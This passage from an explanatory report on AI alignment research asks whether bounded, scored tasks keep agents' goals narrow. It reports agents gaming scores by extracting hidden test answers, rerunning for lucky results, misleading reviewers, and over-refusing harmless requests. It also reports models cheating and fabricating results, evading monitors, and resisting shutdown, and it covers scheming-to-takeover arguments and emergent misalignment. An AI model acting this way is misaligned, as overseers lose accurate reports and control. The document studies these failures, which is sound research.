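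The proposals help least with flawed proxies, because a bounded service can still be scored on the wrong measure. Drexler gives the example of competition to produce news that spreads quickly whether or not it is true. Choosing one headline takes seconds and very little computing, so the harm comes from what the score rewards rather than from the size of the task.

### Filling a cauldron

A bounded goal can also call for unbounded effort. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until it floods the workshop. Soares imagines that Mickey has written a program that scores possible outcomes and looks for actions with a high expected score. One fault is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, but the program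 would have another fault even if all he wanted was a full cauldron.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the broom a deadline of 1 p.m. and a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then. Otherwise the score is 0. The job concerns one cauldron and one morning, and extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full enough. But the broom does not know for certain that it is full, so it maximises

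expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

Suppose that P(full) is 0.99 after the first few buckets, and that each further bucket or inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The probability rises to 0.999, then 0.9999, then 0.99999, with gains of 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, because a camera might be faulty or a memory wrong, and a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to something like this. If effort carries no penalty, another bucket is always worth fetching. The deadline sets when the cauldron must be full, but it doesn't limit what the broom may use before then. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips has the same problem.

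For the same reason, the broom can gain by preventing anyone from switching it off too early. Soares considers a score that rewards the broom for stopping once someone presses a suspend button. This gives the broom a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. Mickey could remove that reason by giving both outcomes the same expected score, but this is equivalent to making the broom treat a press as impossible. The broom would leave the button alone, but it would also treat the button's code as useless and accept a software update that deleted it.

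Like Omohundro's argument, this example assumes a system that maximises expected score, so it is weak evidence about what current agents will do. It is a stronger objection to the idea that a goal's wording can keep an agent's effort small. Soares still favours limited goals as a better starting point than trying to solve all of morality.

### Stopping at good enough

The most direct reply is to penalize effort, as Drexler proposes. Suppose each bucket or inspection subtracts 0.0005 points from the broom's score. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.009 and the next step gains 0.0009, so the broom takes both. The step after that would gain only 0.00009, so it stops. But the penalty discourages only the use of things Mickey has included in it. If it covers the broom's own effort but not a neighbour's brooms, the broom has a reason to use the neighbour's. Penalties must also apply inside the system.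 Arbital's *Limited AGI* requires each part to attempt only a bounded amount, because a component that tries to save as much memory as possible can be open-ended even if the main task is not.

Another option is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. The broom then gains nothing by raising the chance from 99% to 99.9%. But extreme plans also meet the threshold, including flooding the workshop or building a second machine that maximises the probability without limit. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, the central unsolved difficulty is that a system designed to accept "good enough" results may build another that keeps maximising.

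Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is meant to avoid this. In a simple version, the agent starts with the range of plans that people might ordinarily try, ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top 1%. If one in a million of the ordinary plans is disastrous, the agent's chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000, even if they all rank in the top 1%. Very few ordinary plans involve building a superhuman optimiser, so the agent is unlikely to do it. Picking at random from the top 1% is also less likely to exploit flaws in the score than always picking the highest-scoring plan.

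The protection weakens if the agent makes a new choice at every step. Each choice can make a given action up to 100 times as likely, so over three steps a disastrous sequence could become up to a million times as likely, a limit too loose to offer much protection. Arbital also points out that very good long-term results may be improbable under ordinary behaviour, so a quantilizer would tend to miss them. This is a serious drawback for research, because a major discovery usually depends on something few people would have tried.

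Developers could also penalise side effects. An agent that has to paint one car pink would lose points for everything else it changed. This is easier to specify than a full list of harms, because the agent can avoid unnecessary changes without knowing which ones people would mind. However, an agent that minimises the penalty as hard as possible may take strange actions to remove the last trace of its influence. A useful discovery would also count as a large effect unless developers made an exception for it. Arbital therefore suggests combining an achievable goal, a penalty for side effects and mild optimisation of both, so that a flaw in one part is less likely to be disastrous.

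Developers can limit an agent from outside without solving these design problems. A spending cap, a deadline enforced by other software or a restricted account works even if the agent hasn't learned the modest goal its instructions describe, as long as the agent cannot get around it. Chen and colleagues protected the held-out data in the honesty task this way.

### Subgoals before the deadline

Summarizing Drexler's argument, Shah writes that a service with a bounded task will not have the usual instrumental subgoals "unless the subgoals are helpful for the task before reaching the bound". This exception is important for research agents because more computing power can help within hours.

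A short calculation shows when it applies. Suppose an agent has T hours, and can spend a of them gaining access to extra machines that make it k times as fast. This gets more work done if

k × (T − a) > T

If getting access to extra machines takes three hours and doubles an agent's speed, an agent with 48 hours can do 90 hours' worth of work. An agent with only five hours would do four hours' worth, so it is better off just starting the task. But if the extra machines make it ten times as fast, even the agent with five hours can do 20 hours' worth. A short deadline rules out slow ways of gaining resources but not quick ones, such as using a password that someone left in a file. The time limit therefore needs to be combined with limits on access, and a penalty for using compute helps only if it covers machines that the agent was never supposed to use.

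A bounded task can also produce something with unbounded effects. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai asks what would prevent a planning service from proposing a cure for cancer that involved human extinction and deceiving anyone who might object. The service could write its plan within the time allowed, use few resources and then stop. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan, not the service. People could read the plan and ask for one that interprets their request sensibly. He thinks this makes the problem easier, but admits he "can't really say why".

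Drexler's design offers more protection than a single planner would. Several systems propose plans, others with different information criticise them, and a person chooses. Wei Dai worries that someone in a hurry will skip the stage meant for human readers and send the plans straight to machines. The planner's limits would offer no protection then, because it would already have finished its task.

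## Do agents do what was meant when a research task has a score?

People can test these arguments by giving agents scored research tasks and examining how the agents earned their scores. The results depend heavily on how closely the score matches what people want. The match is closest in mathematics, where a formal statement of a theorem is almost a complete specification.

### A proof and the statement it proves

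Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. It states that every zero of the function (an input at which it equals zero) with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean.

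Nobody could read all of that, but the proof could be checked without doing so. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. Programs verified all of this except the correctness of the statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that did not depend on Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Lean's own checker went through all 175,187 modules and rejected none.

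A program cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal version had covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would have been trivially true, because the zeta function has no zeros there. An agent could have proved it easily and passed every automatic check. The risk was small in this case because the statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

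The release also contains theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, and supplies its own statements of them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks what each clause in the twenty-odd lines of statements excludes. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is 0, so changing "greater than 0" to "0 or greater" would make the theorem false. That mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and the agent would fail. Mistakes that make a statement weaker than people intended are more dangerous, because the agent can then prove the statement without proving what was meant.

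The proof checkers were also a possible weak point. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in proof checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at looking for them. Some people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it to check Alpöge's release.

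So the agent did what the specification required, and the specification was right, but it covered only whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and at the end of its certificate the Lean community says it looks forward to seeing the proof's new ideas explained.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Experimental research has no equivalent of a proof checker, but some problems have a numerical measure of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one such problem, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem matters in alignment because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

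The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion. On the main dataset, the teacher labelled pairs of chat replies according to which was better, and it made many mistakes. A good training method would let the student learn from these labels without picking up the mistakes. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

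Suppose the teacher gets 60% of cases right and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% with only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent per hour. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, chose its own experiments, and shared findings and code with the others.

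The two results are not quite comparable, because the researchers were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be error that happened to favour the winner, as in the earlier calculation about proxies.

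Testing the methods on new data gives a better idea of what the agents had found. Wen and colleagues did this with two of them, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, where most of the older methods reached about 0.2. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

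A trial on a production model went worse. The researchers chose a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on each type of example.
3. Combine the two into a probability that each label is correct.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve them, and repeat.

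The method had nearly closed the gap on small models, but when Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the best version gained only half a point on a held-out test, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in too simple a way, and they may be right, since they tried only one.

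The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- They exploited accidental patterns in the data that went along with the correct labels.
- They trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result.
- They extracted some hidden test answers through the scoring service.
- They ran the computer code they were supposed to judge, and so needed neither the teacher nor the student.

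The researchers had not predicted any of these. Running the code is an effective way to find out whether it works, and it would have satisfied someone who only wanted correct labels. It counted as cheating because the code stood in for future work that people will have no easy way to check, and the score did not reflect that purpose. The mathematics and coding data had so many weaknesses of this sort that Wen and colleagues let the agents optimise only on the chat data and kept the rest for testing.

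### Ten alignment failures

The honesty task was one of ten in Chen and colleagues' August 2026 follow-up study. Other agents worked on failures such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), obeying instructions hidden in a document, making claims that a source does not support, and leaking private information. They improved small open models with two to seven billion parameters, under the rules already described. Each failure had three to five tests, whose scores were combined into one number using the geometric mean.

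Each failure also had a held-out test of a different kind from the scored tests. For hidden instructions, the scored tests used ordinary text, while the held-out test had the model use software tools. For unsupported claims, the held-out test used a different dataset about summaries. On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods that the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

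Chen and colleagues then tested the improved models with automated audits that they had not used to choose any method. The models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. This is stronger evidence than a high PGR in the April study, where the agents could keep consulting the final test.

The audits also give a hint of how much the hardest optimisation helped. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places in the ranking and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

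| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method audited | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods scored higher than those in the middle of the ranking but had nearly the same audit results. With so few methods, slow improvement could easily look like none, and Chen and colleagues treat the question as open. The lowest-ranked deception method had a small positive score but left the model more deceptive than before.

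For comparison, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero, though a round or two of tuning might have changed that. On the honesty task, the best human idea and the best agent method both centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it does in neutral conditions. The agents' advantage seems to come mostly from being able to try so many things, at about $4 an hour in model use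 compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned.

The last experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. In this experiment, however, the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

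A monitor reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for attempted cheating. In 26 cases an agent re-ran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, as agents had done in April. In ten it imitated the format of a test in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some attempts did more than one). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only attempts the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to hide.

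### One test or several

Chen and colleagues also removed the variety from their tests, which bears directly on the case for giving agents many varied tasks. One team worked on hidden instructions with a single scored test, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On the two other tests that the full study used for scoring, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

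They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different test. All three raised their own scores, but their winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the tests they had not seen. Many methods had simply made the model refuse more often. On one test, methods that broke the study's limit on refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the distance to a perfect score, while methods within the limit closed 28.6%. The most extreme method produced a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests.

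A likely explanation is that different tests have different flaws, so a trick that works on one fails on the next. Because the geometric mean also gives no credit for improving one test alone, real improvement becomes the easiest way to raise the total. This supports using varied tests more strongly than any theoretical argument, though Chen and colleagues tried single tests on only two of the ten failures.

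The scored jailbreak tests used three types of attack, which people chose because they already understood what the attacks had in common. Many unrelated tasks would not have had the same effect. People need a fairly clear idea of the broad aim to choose narrow tests that together cover it.

Using a variety of tests does not help with a flaw they all share. In a week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, a larger open model. The best acceptable attempt scored 21.61 out of 100. Another scored 48.02 and did better on nine of the ten kinds, but it did so by refusing many harmless requests. A model that refuses more looks safer on nearly any test of harmful behaviour. The researchers had expected this and set a limit on refusals in advance. Of the 73 attempts their checks rejected, 69 had exceeded that limit.

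These results are about the methods that agents discovered. They don't show how practice on varied tasks would affect the agents' own aims.

### How much direction to give

An agent with a narrow objective can still be left to choose its own method. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full training run, their agents did worse than with no prescribed steps. The sequence pushed agents into compute-heavy runs before they had tested a doubtful assumption. Without it, they tended to try a quick, small experiment first. Agents also did much worse when they chose from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. Many ideas that sounded sensible did not work, and agents committed to them could not change their approach. Both findings come from development runs, and the researchers did not confirm them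 at full scale.

Broad suggestions did help in the April study. One team of nine agents received nine different directions, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and a second team received none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches.

Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in August, when they ran 21 teams of agents on jailbreaks. Seven teams started without a human idea, seven gave all five agents the same idea, and seven gave each agent a different one. Different ideas widened the search at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents converged on one family of techniques. The teams without a human idea finished ahead by less than the margin of error.

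Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wen and colleagues gave vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave complete proposals. The later agents also ran on a newer model and worked on a different problem. But part of the earlier benefit may have been luck, because the April comparison had only one team of each type, while the August one had seven.

Together, the findings favour saying precisely what counts as success and what is forbidden, and leaving the method to the agent. That freedom let agents find better methods in April, but it also let them find shortcuts that nobody had thought to forbid.

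### Cheating as a problem for measurement

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found similar shortcuts in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task does not allow, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. OpenAI's safety documentation, as quoted by R&D World, also mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

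The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these cases.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The largest is more than 20 times the smallest, although the model and the tasks were the same. Purely automatic scoring would have produced the largest, and the more cautious figures required someone to judge what the task's authors would have allowed. METR adds that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. It also isn't comparable with the 2.4% in the August study, which involved a different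 model, different tasks and reviewers who approved code before it ran.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Either real improvement or better concealment would produce that result. According to METR, ordinary tests before a model's release cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

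Even honest results have become harder to interpret. By early 2026, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Longer tasks need human testers who can spend that long on them, and estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the estimated time horizon of any one model.

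An automatic test can also be too easy to pass, even when no one cheats. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites an earlier METR finding that many code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests are not good enough for the project to accept. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In November 2026 METR extended its task suite with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, which no automatic test can score.

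### Which repairs held

Some repairs to these tasks solved a problem completely. In August, the held-out data was kept under a separate account, and none of the confirmed cheating attempts reached it. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before training began. A monitor compared this description with the code, so the agent could not make up a better reason for its method after seeing the result.

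Other repairs stopped one form of a problem and left room for the next.

| Repair | What it fixed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April: use code written by several models, so that one model's style would not reveal the answers | One model's habits were no longer a clue | Agents worked out which model had written what, and used that as a clue |
| April: limit the number of submissions | About ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the cheating | At any practical limit, agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways |
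| August: limit refusals of harmless requests | The methods that gained most from refusing were out | GLM-4-32B's best accepted method was right at the limit |
| August: reject methods that damage general abilities | Large losses were out | Following instructions got worse in all ten winning models |

In five of the ten failures, instruction-following fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, about the largest drop the check allowed. Each drop was within its own margin of error. But if the changes were due to chance and the ten runs were independent, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times. Several runs started from the same model, so they were not fully independent, but some real loss seems likely.

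The repairs that lasted either removed something the agent could do or locked in a description before the agent had a reason to change it. When a repair only altered the score or added a threshold, the agents kept searching and often found something the new rule did not measure. Mathematics avoided this problem because a checker can itself be proved correct. No comparable proof exists for a measure of honesty or harmful behaviour, so people have to keep looking for flaws in those measures.

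Wen and colleagues therefore expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents are not yet much help with that. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

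## Does training on many concrete tasks keep an AI's aims narrow?

The agents that worked on honesty and jailbreaks ran on general models, which developers had already trained on many other tasks. That earlier training can affect a model's learned goal as well as its abilities, even when its current instructions are narrow.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because someone searched through possible designs for one that would do this. It has no goal, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Training usually produces systems without goals too, but it can also produce a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimiser, which searches through possible plans and picks those that score well by an internal standard.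 Nobody writes this standard, and training keeps whichever one led to good results on the training tasks.

### Why variety favours search

Training can give a system a ready-made response to each kind of situation, or a general ability to work out responses as needed. Ready-made rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but they are much less useful when most situations are new. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect varied tasks to favour systems that search for a response.

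They sketch the argument with a toy formula. Suppose there are N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different strategy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the number of candidate strategies. Spending f(x) of these bits gives the system the ability to do x bits of searching by itself on whatever task it meets. The total optimisation that each task receives is then

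(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N kinds of task, but the system can apply all its search to its current task. Suppose that P is 10,000 and, for illustration, that building x bits of search takes x² bits. The table shows the split between tuning and search that puts the most optimisation into each task.

| Kinds of task | Built-in tuning per task | Search by the system | Share from search |
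|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 bits | 5 bits | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 bits | 50 bits | 40% |
| 200 | 0 bits | 100 bits | 100% |

The figures depend on the resources search is assumed to need, but search becomes more worthwhile as tasks become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the formula makes many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful one here is that every kind of task needs its own strategy. Thousands of coding problems have a lot in common, so N may be far smaller than the number of tasks. But shared structure can also favour search, because training tends to prefer simple solutions, and a short procedure that solves any maze can be simpler than a long list of turns for one maze.

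Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting what each system trains on, for instance by building many separate services as Drexler proposed. Dividing varied tasks among systems reduces each system's use of search, whereas training one system on all of them increases it. In the example above, developers could divide the same 10,000 bits among 100 systems with one kind of task each. Each system would get 100 bits and use only half a bit's worth of search. But each task would receive about 100 bits of optimisation in total, compared with 125 in the single system, so the separate systems would be somewhat worse at their tasks. This may be partly why developers have mostly preferred general models.

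A system that searches is not necessarily misaligned. Whether it is depends on what it searches for, and variety affects that differently.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues study agents that keep their abilities in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because it can happen even when the reward is correct.

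The main example from Langosco and colleagues is a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that pursues the coin earns the same reward as one that pursues the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava.

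The program that generated the training levels already varied their layouts and dangers, which is why the agent could run and jump so well in levels it had never seen. That variety gave it the skill to pursue the wrong goal but didn't correct the goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

The 2% figure does not apply to other games. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become unreliable. Moving a coin is also easy once somebody has thought of it, but developers of a research agent would have to guess which unintended goals fit all of its training tasks, and then invent tasks where those goals lead to different behaviour.

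Language models make similar mistakes from a handful of examples. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed the model Gopher ten conversations about sums with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" because it had learned to ask at least one question.

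Shah and colleagues also describe a game in which an agent collects apples for points while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem. Even the short games gave enough information to tell the two goals apart, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields still did well in them, so training did not correct the wrong goal. A time limit during training therefore does not guarantee that an agent learns a goal with a time limit, and it can keep developers from noticing that the agent has learned the wrong goal.

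These experiments are good evidence that a correct reward can produce an unintended goal. They provide little evidence about whether the agents search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and don't require the agent to represent it internally.

### Learning to please the grader

As developers add more varied tasks, fewer goals fit all of them. Going to the right doesn't help with writing software. But earning a high score fits every task with a score, however varied the tasks are. In 2022 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that training might teach a model something like this. She imagines a company that trains one model on coding, games, forecasting, business advice and much else, with rewards from people and automatic measures. Her argument runs as follows:

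1. Varied and difficult tasks give the model a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative plans.
2. The model therefore also understands how its training works and what its human graders tend to believe and overlook.
3. Graders sometimes make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes earns more than an honest one.
4. Training favours a model that knowingly takes these opportunities and looks well behaved the rest of the time. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
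5. Once many copies of the model are doing research that people can barely follow, it can earn more, or better pursue whatever else it wants, by taking control from them.

Step 4 requires only a few grading mistakes. Suppose that honesty gets full marks on 9,990 of 10,000 tasks, but a flattering falsehood scores higher on the other ten. A model that is honest only when honesty scores highest will outscore one that is always honest. If developers find and correct all ten tasks, the two models score the same, so training still doesn't favor the always-honest one. Cotra considers more varied training as a remedy. She expects it to remove bad habits that raise scores only in particular situations, but it would still reward whatever scores highest. New kinds of tasks can also introduce new kinds of grading mistakes, unless each task has a reliable check.

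Cotra's argument explicitly assumes that the company builds the most powerful model it can, that it takes only basic safety measures, and that this kind of training is enough to automate advanced research. She also sets aside training many small models on specialised tasks and having people connect them. Her argument, like that of Hubinger and colleagues, therefore concerns variety within one system.

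Step 4 is the least certain. Training can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces, and the model may settle into simple, honest habits that are good enough. Cotra thinks it would be risky to rely on this, but she has no experiment that rules it out. In the April study, the agents that extracted test answers through the scoring service behaved as her argument predicts. But they had instructions to raise a score, so they may have been following them too literally, with no lasting desire for high scores.

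### Six thousand coding tasks

Some experiments test more directly whether training on a narrow task affects only how a model does that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; first results released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

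Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Betley and colleagues asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

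Training on secure code did not cause the broader misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a security class. The flaws in the code therefore cannot explain the change on their own. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code is malicious, and a model that learns to answer like one may also act maliciously in other situations.

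Studies of what happens inside the models fit this explanation. Betley and colleagues describe research that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern, which then appears in answers about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise traces the effect to something present before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues successfully used a model's internal activity on each question before the training to predict how aligned its answer would be afterward. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published in November 2026, describes the reason for such broad effects as contested.

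The 6,000 tasks were narrow, but GPT-4o had already learned about many kinds of people and behaviour, and the training seems to have made one of those kinds more prominent. If this explanation is right, it matters for the proposal to build many restricted systems, because a general model given extra training for one job differs from a system that has only ever learned that job.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

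Betley and colleagues wrote the bad behaviour into the training data. In November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case where rewards reinforced bad behaviour. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, with tests that a model could pass by cheating. The models had learned about the cheats from their prompts or from specially written documents. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned.

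The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions given during training. The developers told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This resembles the result when insecure code was explicitly requested, because in both cases the same action no longer implied bad intent.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail. A model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The misalignment score combined eight measures from automated audits with two invented scenarios. In one, the model works as a trading assistant,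 learns that its role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and can invent a violation.

Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had not cheated. Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably and defended that view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while models not trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A model's stated values are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

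An earlier replication from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had weaker results. It used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to cheat but didn't consistently become misaligned. After training with hints about the cheats, the most misaligned model misbehaved in 6.4% of cases on average. One small model trained on documents about the cheats reached 12.8%, mainly because it framed the human manager 65% of the time. A comparison model that had no chance to cheat had also drifted towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain all of this misbehaviour. In another version of the experiment, the largest model was less misaligned after training than before.

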